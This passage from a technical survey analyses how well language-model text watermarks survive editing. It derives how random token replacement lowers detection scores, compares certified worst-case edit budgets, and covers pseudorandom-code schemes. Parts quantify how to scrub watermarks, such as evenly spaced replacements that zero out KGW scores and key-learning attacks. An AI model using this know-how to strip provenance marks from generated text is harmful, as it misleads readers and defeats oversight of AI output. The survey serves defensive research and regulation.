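The 200-token passage has 150 green tokens, with γ = 0.5 and z₀ = 7.07. With h = 1 and ε = 0.3, a position keeps its signal with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The expected green share falls from 75% to about 62%, or 124.5 tokens, and the z-score falls to 3.46. The earlier comparison of four detection measures started from this score.

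Several 2026 papers derived this rule for quite different watermarks. Corradetti (2026), in *Linguistic Holonomy and Statistical Watermarks*, proved it for green-list schemes and for the Gumbel trick with a hashed context. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, derived it for a one-round version of SynthID-Text's tournament. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) gives the same expression for a watermark in synthetic audio, where some tokens change when the detector converts the sound back into tokens. *TANGO* (2026) covers language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its detector checks small groups of tokens against each other, and random corruption multiplies the expected score by 1 − ε once for each token in the group.

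The derivation does not depend on how the generator raised g, so the rule applies to both biased and unbiased schemes. Corradetti concludes that preserving the model's output distribution does not protect against this weakness, which comes from hashing the context.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the attacker replaces each token independently with the same probability and chooses replacements without regard to the key. It also assumes that the text keeps its length and its division into tokens, and that each damaged position gets a fresh random colour, as in unwatermarked text.

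Some attacks break these assumptions. In *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in which GPT-4 wrote eight paraphrases of a sentence, changing only its green words, and the attacker kept the one that turned the most of them red. This lowered detection more than random replacement did at the same rate. Insertions and deletions shift the tokens, so the rule holds only approximately for these edits. Repeated phrases always get the same colours, so the colours in repetitive text are not all independent.

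Watermark strength also varies within a text. Random replacement hits strong and weak positions equally often, so this variation does not change the average. It matters for synonym swaps, which fall mainly on the strong positions. Corradetti treats the rule as an upper limit on what survives in real text.

The rule is very accurate in simulations that meet its assumptions. Corradetti generated 400-token sequences from an artificial vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, watermarked them with h from 0 to 3, and replaced up to half of the tokens. On average, the surviving fraction of the z-score differed from (1 − ε)^(h+1) by about 0.002. At ε = 0.5, the measured fractions for h = 0 to 3 were 0.499, 0.247, 0.125 and 0.065, where the rule predicts 0.500, 0.250, 0.125 and 0.063. Delbianco and colleagues ran a similar test with h = 1, 2 and 4 and found differences of at most 0.01.

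### The cost of each extra token of context

The table applies the rule to the same passage for three context widths. Unigram has h = 0, the basic KGW scheme has h = 1 and SynthID-Text has h = 4. All three rows start from z₀ = 7.07 to isolate the effect of h, although real schemes start from different scores.

| Context width | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε at which the average z is 4 |
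|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 6.36 | 5.66 | 4.95 | 3.54 | 0.43 |
| h = 1 | 5.73 | 4.53 | 3.46 | 1.77 | 0.25 |
| h = 4 | 4.18 | 2.32 | 1.19 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The last column gives the critical attack strength for a detector with a threshold of z = 4. It comes from solving the rule for ε:

ε = 1 − (4/z₀)^(1/(h+1))

At the critical ε, the average score equals the threshold, so the detector catches only about half of the texts. With h = 4, replacing one token in nine reaches this point.

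A detector with an FPR of 1% has a threshold of 2.33. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, 95% of them lie above the average minus 1.645, so the average has to be 2.33 + 1.645 = 3.97, or almost 4, for the detector to catch 95% of watermarked texts. For this passage, the critical strengths of 0.43, 0.25 and 0.11 are therefore also about the most that each scheme can tolerate if the provider wants 95% detection at an FPR of 1%.

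A stronger watermark adds little tolerance when h is large. Doubling z₀ from 7.07 to 14.14 raises the critical ε from 0.43 to 0.72 at h = 0, from 0.25 to 0.47 at h = 1, and only from 0.11 to 0.22 at h = 4.

### Why the evidence falls faster than the number of surviving positions

Random replacement lowers the score more than cutting the text down to its surviving positions would. At h = 1 and ε = 0.3, about 98 of the 200 positions still carry their full signal. A 98-token text with the original green share would score 7.07 × √0.49 = 4.95, but the attacked text scores 3.46 on average. The detector cannot identify the 98 surviving positions, so it also counts the other 102, which add random variation but no signal.

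Delbianco and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a fairly weak watermark with h = 4, in which a token scored 1 with probability 59.5% instead of 50%. They looked for the largest ε at which the detector still caught 95% of the texts at an FPR of 1%. For 4,000 tokens, the limit was about 20%, whereas a provider who counted only the surviving positions would have claimed 36%. For 1,000 tokens, the limit was 7.9%, as the rule predicts.

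A longer text can make up for the loss. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, while the attack multiplies it by (1 − ε)^(h+1). To restore the original score, the text has to be longer by a factor of

(1 − ε)^(−2(h+1))

| ε | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

With h = 1 and 30% of its tokens replaced, a text needs about 830 tokens to reach the z-score that 200 tokens gave before the attack. With γ = 0.5 and a green share of 75%, an unattacked text reaches the detection threshold of z = 4 at 64 tokens. After 30% replacement, it needs 267 tokens at h = 1 and nearly 2,300 at h = 4. After 50% replacement at h = 4, it needs about 65,000.

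These lengths matter for regulation because the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act's marking rules asks signatories to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a detector that could also return "inconclusive". With h = 4 and 10% of the tokens replaced, it confirmed the watermark in 24% of watermarked texts of 200 tokens and in 90% of those of 3,200 tokens. They warn regulators that requiring watermarks in short texts does not guarantee that anyone can detect them afterwards.

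The p-value reacts to an attack even more sharply than the z-score. For large z, the normal curve gives approximately

p ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

The exponent contains z², so log p falls roughly with the square of the z-score. An attack that multiplies z by 0.49 therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.24. In the example, z²/2 drops from 25 to 6, and the p-value rises by more than eight orders of magnitude, from 8 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Readers can still test the rule against published median p-values if they first convert them back to z-scores.

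Delbianco and colleagues express the same loss in bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a watermark. A detector given the expected green share gets about 38 bits on average from the unattacked passage and about 8.7 after the attack. Those 8.7 bits multiply the odds by roughly 400, which is still useful evidence but far weaker than before.

### The pattern of the replacements

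Corradetti's main theorem is more general than the rule. For any pattern of replacements that ignores the key and keeps the length the same, the expected z-score is z₀ times the share of positions whose whole group of h + 1 tokens is intact. That share is (1 − ε)^(h+1) when the replacements fall at random, and it differs for other patterns.

Corradetti simulated three patterns with h = 1. The table shows the fraction of the z-score that survived.

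| Share of tokens replaced | Random positions | One continuous block | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

When the replaced tokens form one block, the attack damages hardly any positions outside it, and a scheme with h = 1 does almost as well as Unigram. When they are evenly spaced, the damage overlaps as little as possible. With h = 1, replacing every second token leaves no intact pair, so the expected score is zero even though half of the original tokens remain. In general, replacing every (h + 1)th token reduces the expected score to zero. For h = 4 this means one token in five, while replacing the same number of tokens at random would leave about a third of the score.

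The attacker needs to know h for this, but not the key. An attacker who also has the key can do still more damage, and only worst-case bounds cover that case. Ordinary editing probably does less damage than random replacement, since people and translation programs tend to rewrite whole phrases. Random replacement therefore falls between targeted attacks and ordinary editing, and a reported ε does not determine how much of the watermark should survive unless the pattern of edits is also known.

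### Attack amplification and the cost of a small context

Changing one token also damages the evidence at later positions, an effect called attack amplification. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate it with h = 5 and γ = 0.5, where a single change randomizes the green lists of the next five tokens. If all five were green, an average of 2.5 turn red. At low ε, each replacement removes the evidence at about h + 1 positions, so the z-score falls by a fraction of roughly (h + 1)ε.

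At higher ε the damaged groups overlap, so each further replacement damages fewer new positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 green tokens in which an attacker without the key replaces 200. They estimated that 200 tokens would turn red at h = 1, counting each replaced token and its successor as two damaged positions, or 400 in total. When the replacements fall at random positions, some replaced tokens are neighbours, so the rule gives 360 damaged positions and about 180 red tokens.

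A provider can avoid most of the amplification by using the variant of KGW that depends on only one of the h preceding tokens. To pick that token, the program hashes the current token with each of the h before it separately and uses the lowest result as the seed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that changing one token disturbs each of the next h positions with probability 1/h, so it spoils about one later position however large h is.

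That estimate is somewhat too low because it counts only the case where the attacker replaces the token that supplied the seed. The seed also changes if the new token has the lowest hash value in the window. Counting both cases, the seed changes with probability 2/(h + 1), which is 40% rather than 25% at h = 4. If the attacker replaces k of the h earlier tokens, the seed stays the same with probability (h − k)/(h + k), because the h old values and the k new ones are all equally likely to be the lowest.

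The variant is still a large improvement. Averaging over k, and requiring that the current token survives as well, gives these expected scores for the passage with z₀ = 7.07:

| Seeding rule | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 preceding tokens | 4.18 | 2.32 | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| Lowest hash among 4 preceding tokens | 5.39 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 1.32 |
| The 1 preceding token | 5.73 | 4.53 | 3.46 | 1.77 |

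Under random replacement, the lowest-hash rule with a window of four is nearly as robust as plain KGW with h = 1.

Providers want wide windows because narrow ones make the green lists easier to learn. An attacker who has learned the lists can choose red replacements on purpose, so the assumption that replacements do not depend on the key no longer holds. In *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) also found that forgery, in which someone writes harmful text that the detector attributes to the provider, succeeded much less often as the window grew.

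They also measured how much a wide window weakens detection, using a lowest-hash rule and having ChatGPT rewrite the watermarked texts. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR was 73.5% with a window of 4 tokens, 49.5% with 8, 43.1% with 16 and 32.4% with 32. Unigram reached 91.8%. Random replacement cannot explain such a steep drop, because under the lowest-hash rule the expected score at ε = 0.3 falls by less than a tenth as the window grows from 4 tokens to 32. Rewriting also adds, removes and reorders words, which probably disrupts wide windows more than random replacement does.

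Shen and colleagues reduced the loss by letting the hash function return only 16 different values. Several tokens in a window then often share the lowest value, and any one of them is enough to rebuild the green list. This raised the TPR to 80.3% with a window of 4 and to 53.4% with a window of 32, without making forgery easier. But 16 hash values allow only 16 green lists, and the text became less varied. Their full scheme, SEEK, divides the vocabulary into parts with separate seeds to get more combinations.

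### From the average score to the share of texts detected

The share of texts that a detector catches depends on both the average and the spread of the scores. In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon (2024) derived a formula that includes both. Their scheme, also called WaterMax, does not change the model's probabilities or sampling. The model writes a text in N chunks and produces n drafts of each chunk. A keyed function gives every token a score from a normal distribution, and the program keeps the draft with the highest total. The detector adds up the scores of all the tokens.

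Let α be the share of token scores that an attack leaves intact, and t the threshold for the chosen FPR. Then

TPR ≈ Φ( (α·√N·e(n) − t) / √(1 + α²(v(n) − 1)) )

Here e(n) and v(n) are the average and the variance of the largest of n numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 10, they are 1.54 and 0.34.

The numerator is again the average score. Without an attack, α = 1 and the average is √N·e(n), which is 6.16 for the 16 chunks with 10 drafts each that Giboulot and Furon used in their main tests. The attack multiplies this by α, which is (1 − ε)^(h+1) for random replacement. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score. Without an attack it is only 0.58, compared with 1 for ordinary text, because each chunk is the best of ten drafts. It rises towards 1 as the attack replaces selected scores with random ones.

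In those tests, WaterMax hashed each token together with the five before it, so h = 5. The formula then gives the following detection rates:

| ε | Scores left intact | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.0001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 74% | 99.7% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 85% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 23% | below 0.1% |

Replacing one token in ten still leaves most texts detectable at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of one in a million, which Giboulot and Furon used for their comparisons, the same attack makes nearly all of them undetectable. The predicted detection rates are slightly optimistic because the formula treats the drafts' scores as independent. For a prompt such as "Who are you?", many of the ten drafts will begin with "I am", so the program has less variety to choose from.

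### Comparison with a measured limit of 30% to 50%

Cai and colleagues tested how much random replacement it takes to defeat detection. They watermarked a model's answer to a question, replaced various shares of its tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and tracked the z-score as the text grew longer. Their schemes hashed one preceding token (h = 1). They counted a text as detectable if its z-score fell outside −1.96 to 1.96, the range that contains the scores of 95% of unwatermarked texts. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, the watermark was detectable once the text was longer than 50 tokens, but with more than 50% replaced it was undetectable.

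The rule is consistent with these findings. At h = 1, replacing 30% of the tokens leaves 49% of the score, so a text must score at least 4.0 before the attack to reach 1.96 after it. Replacing 50% leaves 25%, which raises the required score to 7.8. A text that scored between 4.0 and 7.8 would therefore stay above 1.96 after 30% replacement but fall below it after 50%, as Cai and colleagues describe.

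The rule also implies that the 30% and 50% limits rise with text length. A watermark that scores 4.0 at 50 tokens scores 7.8 at about 190 tokens, and at that length or longer it should survive 50% replacement on average. At 60% replacement, it would need about 470 tokens. The figures that Cai and colleagues plotted come from a single prompt, although they report the same trend for most others. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so one text gives only a rough estimate of the limit.

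Their larger experiment used a stricter criterion, a median p-value below 10⁻⁴. On answers to long-form questions, most of the watermarks they tested still met it with up to 30% of the tokens replaced. A p-value of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to z = 3.72, so by the rule, a scheme with h = 1 must have had a median score of at least 7.6 before the attack to meet the criterion at 30% replacement. At γ = 0.5, a 200-token text reaches that score when 77% of its tokens are green. The unattacked KGW texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated at δ = 2 averaged 80%.

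## Theory: guarantees against any replacement within a budget

Multiplying the z-score by (1 − ε)^(h+1) gives the average effect of random replacements, but an attacker who chooses replacements carefully can do more damage. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that, for a given text, no attacker who stays within a fixed budget of edits can evade the detector, whichever tokens they change and whatever they change them to. The strongest guarantees hold even if the attacker has the key.

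A worst-case token replacement can weaken a watermark much more than a random one. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculate both effects in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* for schemes that count green tokens, such as DiPmark and STA-1, and the same arithmetic applies to KGW. With h = 1, γ = 0.5 and a text that is 75% green, replacing a random token lowers the green count by 0.5 on average, and the worst-case replacement lowers it by 2.

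Wu, Cui and colleagues give a general worst-case rule for any detector that adds up token scores. If one edit can affect the scores of at most R tokens and lower each by at most B, then b edits lower the total by at most b·R·B. The detector still catches the text if the total before the edits exceeded the threshold by more than that. For green counts, B = 1 and R = h + 1.

The 200-token passage with 150 green tokens needs 129 to pass the z > 4 test, so it has 21 to spare. The table compares the number of replacements the passage is certain to survive with the random replacement rate at which its average score falls to the threshold.

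| Context width | Replacements it always survives | As a share of the text | Random replacement that brings the average to z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 21 | 10.5% | 43% |
| h = 1 | 10 | 5% | 25% |
| h = 4 | 4 | 2% | 11% |

Weak signals do much worse under this rule. With the weak h = 4 watermark that Delbianco and colleagues simulated, a text of 1,000 tokens, each scoring 0 or 1, totals about 595 points and needs 537 to be detected at an FPR of 1%. One edit can remove up to five points, so only 11 edits, or 1.1% of the text, are certain to leave the watermark detectable, compared with 7.9% under random replacement.

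The rule also needs a limit on what a single token can score. Detectors for the Gumbel trick commonly add up −log(1 − ξ), which has no upper limit as ξ approaches 1, so one token can supply a large part of the evidence and no finite B exists. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) shows this effect in experiments, where edits to the most informative tokens weakened detectors based on sums much more than tests that compare the whole distribution of scores.

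### DiPmark's certified radius

A text's certified radius is the share of its tokens that an attacker can change in any way without defeating detection. Wu and colleagues introduced it for DiPmark. In the worst case, a changed token and the h tokens after it all turn from green to red. One change therefore removes at most h + 1 green tokens, and changing a share ε of a text of T tokens removes at most (h + 1)εT.

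The attacker may also change the length. A longer text needs more green tokens to pass, so the proof assumes the greatest possible length, (1 + ε)T, which the text reaches if every edit is an insertion. Let G be the green count before the attack, Φ = G/T − γ the excess green share, and t the threshold that this excess must reach. The detector still catches the text if

(G − (h + 1)εT) / ((1 + ε)T) − γ ≥ t

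Solving for ε gives the certified radius:

ε₀ = (Φ − t) / (1 + h + γ + t)

(In the DiPmark paper the denominator is 2 + h − γ + t, because γ there is the red share. The two agree.)

For an FPR of at most 1%, the paper's threshold is t = 1.517/√T, which follows from the conservative upper bound on the p-value that DiPmark uses instead of the z-test. For a text of T = 260 tokens, t = 0.094. If 75% of the tokens are green, Φ = 0.25, and with h = 1 and γ = 0.5 the radius is 0.156/2.594, or 6.0%. The detector will therefore still flag this text after any change to 15 or fewer tokens.

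Wu and colleagues also give a simpler radius for attacks that keep the length the same, (Φ − t)/(h + 1). For this text it comes to 7.8%, or 20 tokens. This larger radius also holds for insertions and deletions. The general proof counts every edit as both removing h + 1 green tokens, as a replacement can, and lengthening the text, as an insertion does, but no single edit does both. An insertion can turn the next h tokens red and adds one token to the length, which weakens detection less than a replacement can. A deletion can remove h + 1 green tokens, but it also shortens the text, so fewer green tokens are needed for detection.

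Twenty tokens are roughly fifteen English words. Random replacement would have to reach about 39% before the average score of the same text fell to the threshold.

Longer texts help less here than they do against random edits. With Φ = 0.25 and h = 1, the two limits move as follows:

| Length in tokens | Certified radius against replacement | Random replacement that brings the average to the threshold |
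|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8% (less than one token) | 7% |
| 200 | 7.1% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 11.7% | 75% |

Random replacement always leaves some excess of green tokens, and a long enough text makes even a small excess detectable. An attacker who picks the worst edits can bring the green share down to γ, and then a longer text does not help detection. As T grows, t goes to zero and the radius approaches Φ/(h + 1), which is 12.5% here. Even a text made entirely of green tokens has a radius of at most (1 − γ)/(h + 1), which for γ = 0.5 is 25% at h = 1 and 10% at h = 4.

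A certified radius is specific to each text, and a text that the detector misses before any attack has none. Wu and colleagues applied DiPmark to GPT-4, using the probabilities that OpenAI released for the five most likely tokens at each step, and generated 100 pieces of fiction of 200 tokens each. At an FPR of 1%, the detector detected 97 of them, so the other three had no certified radius. The radius is measured in tokens, not words, so rewriting one rare word can use up three or four tokens of the budget.

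### Unigram and edit distance

Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee for Unigram in terms of edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Their attacker may have any side information and any amount of computing power, but must stay within η edits. The theorem limits how far the z-score can fall:

z after ≥ z before − max{ (1 + γ/2)·η/√T , (1 − γ/2)·η/√(T − η) }

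As printed, the bound is wrong for the paper's z-score. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, turning one green token red lowers z by 0.14, but the bound on the drop is only 0.09. The bound is missing the factor √(γ(1 − γ)) that appears in the z-score's denominator. Dividing by that factor doubles the bound to 0.18, which covers the actual drop.

Schemes are easier to compare by how many green tokens an edit can remove. An edit removes at most one green token under Unigram and up to two under KGW with h = 1. This is why Zhao and colleagues describe Unigram as twice as robust, and why the first table lists 21 replacements for Unigram and 10 for KGW. With wider contexts, an edit can remove up to h + 1 green tokens, so robustness falls in proportion. The factor of two assumes that both schemes start with the same number of green tokens to spare.

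The number of edits that Unigram tolerates grows in proportion to the text length T, because an unattacked score grows with √T while each edit lowers it by an amount proportional to 1/√T. To prove that the score grows this way, Zhao and colleagues assume that the model's output is diverse enough on average and that making a green token more likely now does not make green tokens less likely later. They call the second condition homophily. A prompt that makes the model follow every green token with a red one would violate it.

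A full guarantee also needs a threshold with a proven false positive rate, and here the theory is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues prove that an unwatermarked text stays below a certain z-score with probability 1 − α over the random choice of the green list:

z ≤ √(64·V·log(9/α) / (1 − γ)) + 16·C·log(9/α) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

C is the number of times the most common token occurs, and V is the sum of the squared token counts divided by T, so repetitive text gets a higher limit. C and V are both 1 in the most favourable case, a text of 200 different tokens. With γ = 0.5 and α = 1%, the limit is then about 45, but no text of 200 tokens can score above 14.1. The paper suggests a threshold of 6, based on scores observed in its experiments. The bound on how far edits can lower the score is therefore rigorous, but the false positive rate given with it is not rigorous for texts of ordinary length.

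Watermarks without a green list can also have a linear limit on score loss. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme for models that do not write from left to right. The detector works from a compressed tally of all the tokens in the text. One replacement can shift the tally by at most a fixed amount, so the worst-case loss in score grows in proportion to the number of edits.

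### Edits made without the key

The certificates for DiPmark and Unigram cover attackers who know the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead assume that the attacker sees the text but not the secret list, which lets their guarantees tolerate far more replacement. They proved their bounds for inverse transform sampling (ITS).

Each entry in the ITS list holds a random number u between 0 and 1 and a random ordering of the vocabulary. The generator lays the tokens end to end in that order, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token where u lands. A large u tends to pick a token late in the ordering, so the detector checks whether u is correlated with the token's position. A token with a probability of 99% covers nearly the whole line and is chosen for almost any u, so it provides little evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues call 1 minus the chosen token's probability its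 watermark potential.

Suppose that the attacker replaces some tokens and leaves the rest in place. Let L be the length of the secret list, which must be at least T, and let a be the average potential that survives. To compute a, one adds up the potential of the tokens that the attacker kept, subtracts a tiny amount (1/(|V| − 1), where |V| is the vocabulary size) for each one replaced, and divides by T. The p-value, apart from the floor that the permutation test sets, is then at most

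2L · exp(−T·a² / 288)

The bound shrinks as the text grows no matter how many tokens the attacker replaces, provided that the remaining tokens carry some entropy, so there is no ceiling like the 12.5% in the DiPmark example. An attacker without the list can remove a token's evidence by replacing it but can hardly create evidence in the opposite direction, whereas an attacker with the key can deliberately turn green tokens red.

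However, the constant 288 makes the bound useless for short texts. In experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues, news text from OPT-1.3B had an average potential of 0.67. At that potential, the bound guarantees a p-value of 0.01 only for texts of at least about 9,300 tokens with no attack, or about 41,000 tokens after an attacker replaces a random half of them. In practice the scheme needs only dozens of tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer the bounds as intuition for how detection scales and do not use them to set thresholds.

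The lemma allows the attacker to choose positions as well as replacements, and the positions matter. Answers from Alpaca-7B had an average potential of only 0.28. In the extreme case where 28% of the tokens had all of the potential and the rest were certain, replacing exactly those 28% would leave *a* close to zero, and the bound would guarantee nothing at any length.

Insertions and deletions are harder because they shift the text against the list. Let c be the detector's penalty for each token or list entry it skips, and k the length of the blocks it compares. If inserted and deleted tokens amount to a share ε of the text, with a replacement counting as one of each, the bound becomes

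T·L · (2k)^(k/(4c − 1)) · exp(−k·(a − cε)² / 288)

where a is now the average potential of the original text, and cε must be smaller than a. The middle factor reflects the huge number of ways in which a block can line up with the list once skips are possible. A large penalty c keeps that factor small, but it also makes each real edit more damaging in the last factor. To balance the two, c has to grow with log k, and the bound becomes empty once ε exceeds roughly 1/log k.

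The actual constants make the limit much stricter than that expression suggests. For a = 0.67 and blocks of 1,000 tokens, c must exceed 1,200, so ε must stay below about 0.055%, or one edit in 1,800 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues say that their analysis is not tight, and in their experiments penalties below 1 worked much better than the theory suggests. Their bounds do not cover EXP-edit, because its scores have no upper limit, or the version of ITS used in their experiments, which saves time by using one ordering of the vocabulary for the whole list.

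### A bound that depends on meaning

The guarantees so far depend only on how many tokens change, regardless of the effect on meaning. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposes SIR, a watermark designed to depend on meaning, so that a synonym swap should leave the lists for later tokens nearly unchanged. A second language model turns all the preceding text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small trained network converts the embedding into a value for every token in the vocabulary, nearly always close to +1 or −1. The generator adds these values, multiplied by δ, to the logits. The detector recomputes them and averages the values of the tokens in the text, which should be near zero for unwatermarked writing.

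Their bound on how far an attack can change that average is the sum of every token's contribution, divided by the number of tokens. Each edited token contributes its own value, and each unedited token contributes at most Λ times the distance between the old and new embeddings of the text before it. Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

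If edits hardly move the embeddings, the second part almost vanishes and SIR behaves like Unigram. Whether that happens depends on both the embedding model and Λ. Training stretches the similarities between embeddings over the whole range from −1 to 1, and a steep function then pushes the outputs towards +1 or −1. Both steps make the watermark harder to guess and easier to detect, but they also increase Λ, so a small shift in meaning can flip some tokens between +1 and −1.

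The bound is also not a strict worst case, because Liu and colleagues count the new score of each edited token as zero. A text that is 75% green has an average score of 0.5. Replacing green tokens that make up 20% of the text lowers the average to 0.3 if the new tokens score zero, but to 0.1 if they all score −1. The false positive rate is also approximate, because the network was trained to give unwatermarked text an average near zero, and Liu and colleagues give no guarantee for text unlike its training data.

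They avoid a fixed list because an attacker who can learn something about the key's rules needs fewer edits than one who replaces tokens at random. This applies to every scheme here, and *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) attributes the same weakness to schemes with h = 0.

### Pseudorandom error-correcting codes

Another approach, from cryptography, uses error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, designed codes whose outputs, called codewords, look like random bits to anyone without the key. A language model needs random bits to draw its tokens, and their watermark replaces those bits with a fresh codeword. Each token then tends to agree with its bit of the codeword. The detector recovers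 an approximate version of the bits from the text and tests whether it is close to a codeword.

The hidden structure is a secret collection of parity checks. Each check names a small group of s positions in the codeword whose bits add up to an even number. In a random string, half of the checks hold by chance. In a codeword nearly all of them do, and if each bit is wrong with probability e, a check holds with probability

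1/2 + (1 − 2e)^s / 2

The exponent s reduces robustness as h + 1 does in a hashed scheme, since one wrong bit spoils every check that includes it. Its effect on secrecy is also similar. If s stayed fixed while codewords grew longer, an attacker could find the checks by trying every group of s positions. If s grew too fast, a few errors would make the signal undetectable. Christ and Gunn let s grow in proportion to the logarithm of the codeword's length, which is just slow enough to keep the signal detectable.

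Schemes that hash the preceding ℓ tokens tolerate an error rate of only about 1/ℓ, and after roughly 2^(ℓ/2) texts, contexts begin to repeat and reveal the watermark. To tolerate a constant share of errors, such a scheme must keep ℓ constant, so a few texts are enough to detect the watermark without the key. Pseudorandom codes avoid this trade-off. They tolerate any constant share of random bit substitutions below one half, and no efficient test without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, however many texts it examines. Assuming the text repeats few words, they also survive random deletions.

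The proofs assume that certain problems are hard, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The main one, Learning Parity with Noise, is to distinguish noisy codewords of a random code from random strings. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that one alternative assumption in an earlier version of the paper was false at the parameters Christ and Gunn had chosen, and they repaired the result by changing the parameters. They also found a gap in their robustness proof, because the errors in one part of a long text could depend on codewords in earlier parts. They closed it by encrypting each codeword before use.

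The "any constant share" guarantee applies only to sufficiently long texts. With s = 10 and 20% of the bits wrong, a check holds 50.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the checks are independent, a detector would need over 400,000 of them to reach a z-score of 4.

The guarantee also depends on the error model. The codes of Christ and Gunn handle random changes to the text. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) covers insertions, deletions and replacements chosen by an adversary. Each symbol of its code identifies a position in an underlying codeword, so inserting or deleting a token does not shift the others. This requires a very large vocabulary that grows with the level of security. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) deals with adversaries who adapt their edits to earlier outputs or can query the detector. A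 watermark needs a code that is robust to such queries if it is meant to survive them.

### Text with little entropy

A codeword can influence a token only where the model has a choice. The token's empirical entropy, −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, measures this choice. A token with probability 1/2 has one bit of entropy, and a certain token has none. Earlier robust codes needed a constant share of the tokens to have entropy proportional to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that logarithm is 15.6 bits, and a token has that much entropy only if its probability is one in 50,000 or less. Ordinary prose has far less entropy per token.

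*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduced the requirement to one bit in a constant share of the tokens, whatever the vocabulary size. Its generator embeds the codeword bit by bit.

1. It draws two candidate tokens independently from the model's distribution.
2. A secret hash function turns each candidate into a 0 or a 1.
3. If the two results differ, the generator outputs the candidate whose result matches the codeword bit.
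4. If they are the same, it outputs either candidate at random, and the match is left to chance.

Because the codeword looks random, no efficient observer can distinguish the output of this procedure from the model's ordinary output. At a position with at least one bit of entropy, the two candidates are different tokens at least half the time, and different tokens hash to different bits half the time. In at least a quarter of cases, the generator can therefore pick the token that matches the codeword bit. The other cases match half the time by chance, so at least 5/8 of the bits match.

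If only a share d of the tokens has that much entropy, about 1/2 − d/8 of the codeword is wrong before anyone edits the text, or 45% for d = 40%. Mazor and colleagues prove that random replacement of any constant share of tokens below one half still leaves the error rate under 50%, which is enough for detection with a good code and a long enough text. With 30% of the tokens replaced, they can guarantee only that the error rate is at most 48%. At that rate, under the parity-check code, even checks of five positions would hold only 0.000005 percentage points more often than by chance, and the detector would need about 10¹⁵ of them. The theorem shows that such a watermark can exist in principle, but it does not apply to an essay of a thousand words.

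Their hash function stays the same for a whole codeword, so the detector still uses the right function after tokens are deleted. But errors within a codeword can then be correlated. If the model keeps choosing between the same two tokens, the hash function either gives them different values, which embeds the entire codeword, or gives them the same value, which embeds nothing. The generator therefore writes many codewords in succession, each with a new hash function, and the detector needs to recover only one.

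The table compares the guarantees. Any constant share below the stated limit is allowed, for long enough texts.

| Result | Edits tolerated | Who chooses them | Entropy needed | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | up to half of the bits replaced | chance | proportional to log of the vocabulary size | Learning Parity with Noise |
| Golowich and Moitra | nearly all tokens, any kind of edit | an adversary | grows with the security level | local weak pseudorandom functions |
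| Mazor and colleagues | up to half of the tokens replaced | chance | one bit in a constant share of tokens | Learning Parity with Noise |
| Mazor and colleagues, with a newer code | a small share of tokens, any kind of edit | an adversary | one bit in a constant share of the whole text | "permuted codes" conjecture |

In the last row, the tolerable share of edits shrinks with about the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy. If half as many tokens have that much entropy, the budget falls to about a sixteenth. Some loss is unavoidable, as an example from Mazor and colleagues shows. A model writes a sequence of "Zero" and "One", each with probability 1/2. By changing half of the tokens, an attacker can reach at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that flagged all of these would also flag at least half of all random sequences, so no watermark can survive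 the worst replacement of half the tokens in such text.

*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) describes two schemes that trade off detection against distortion in low-entropy text, where the next token is nearly certain. In tests on edited text, they were about as robust as KGW and the Gumbel trick, but their design comes with no proof of robustness.

### Rewriting that exceeds the budget

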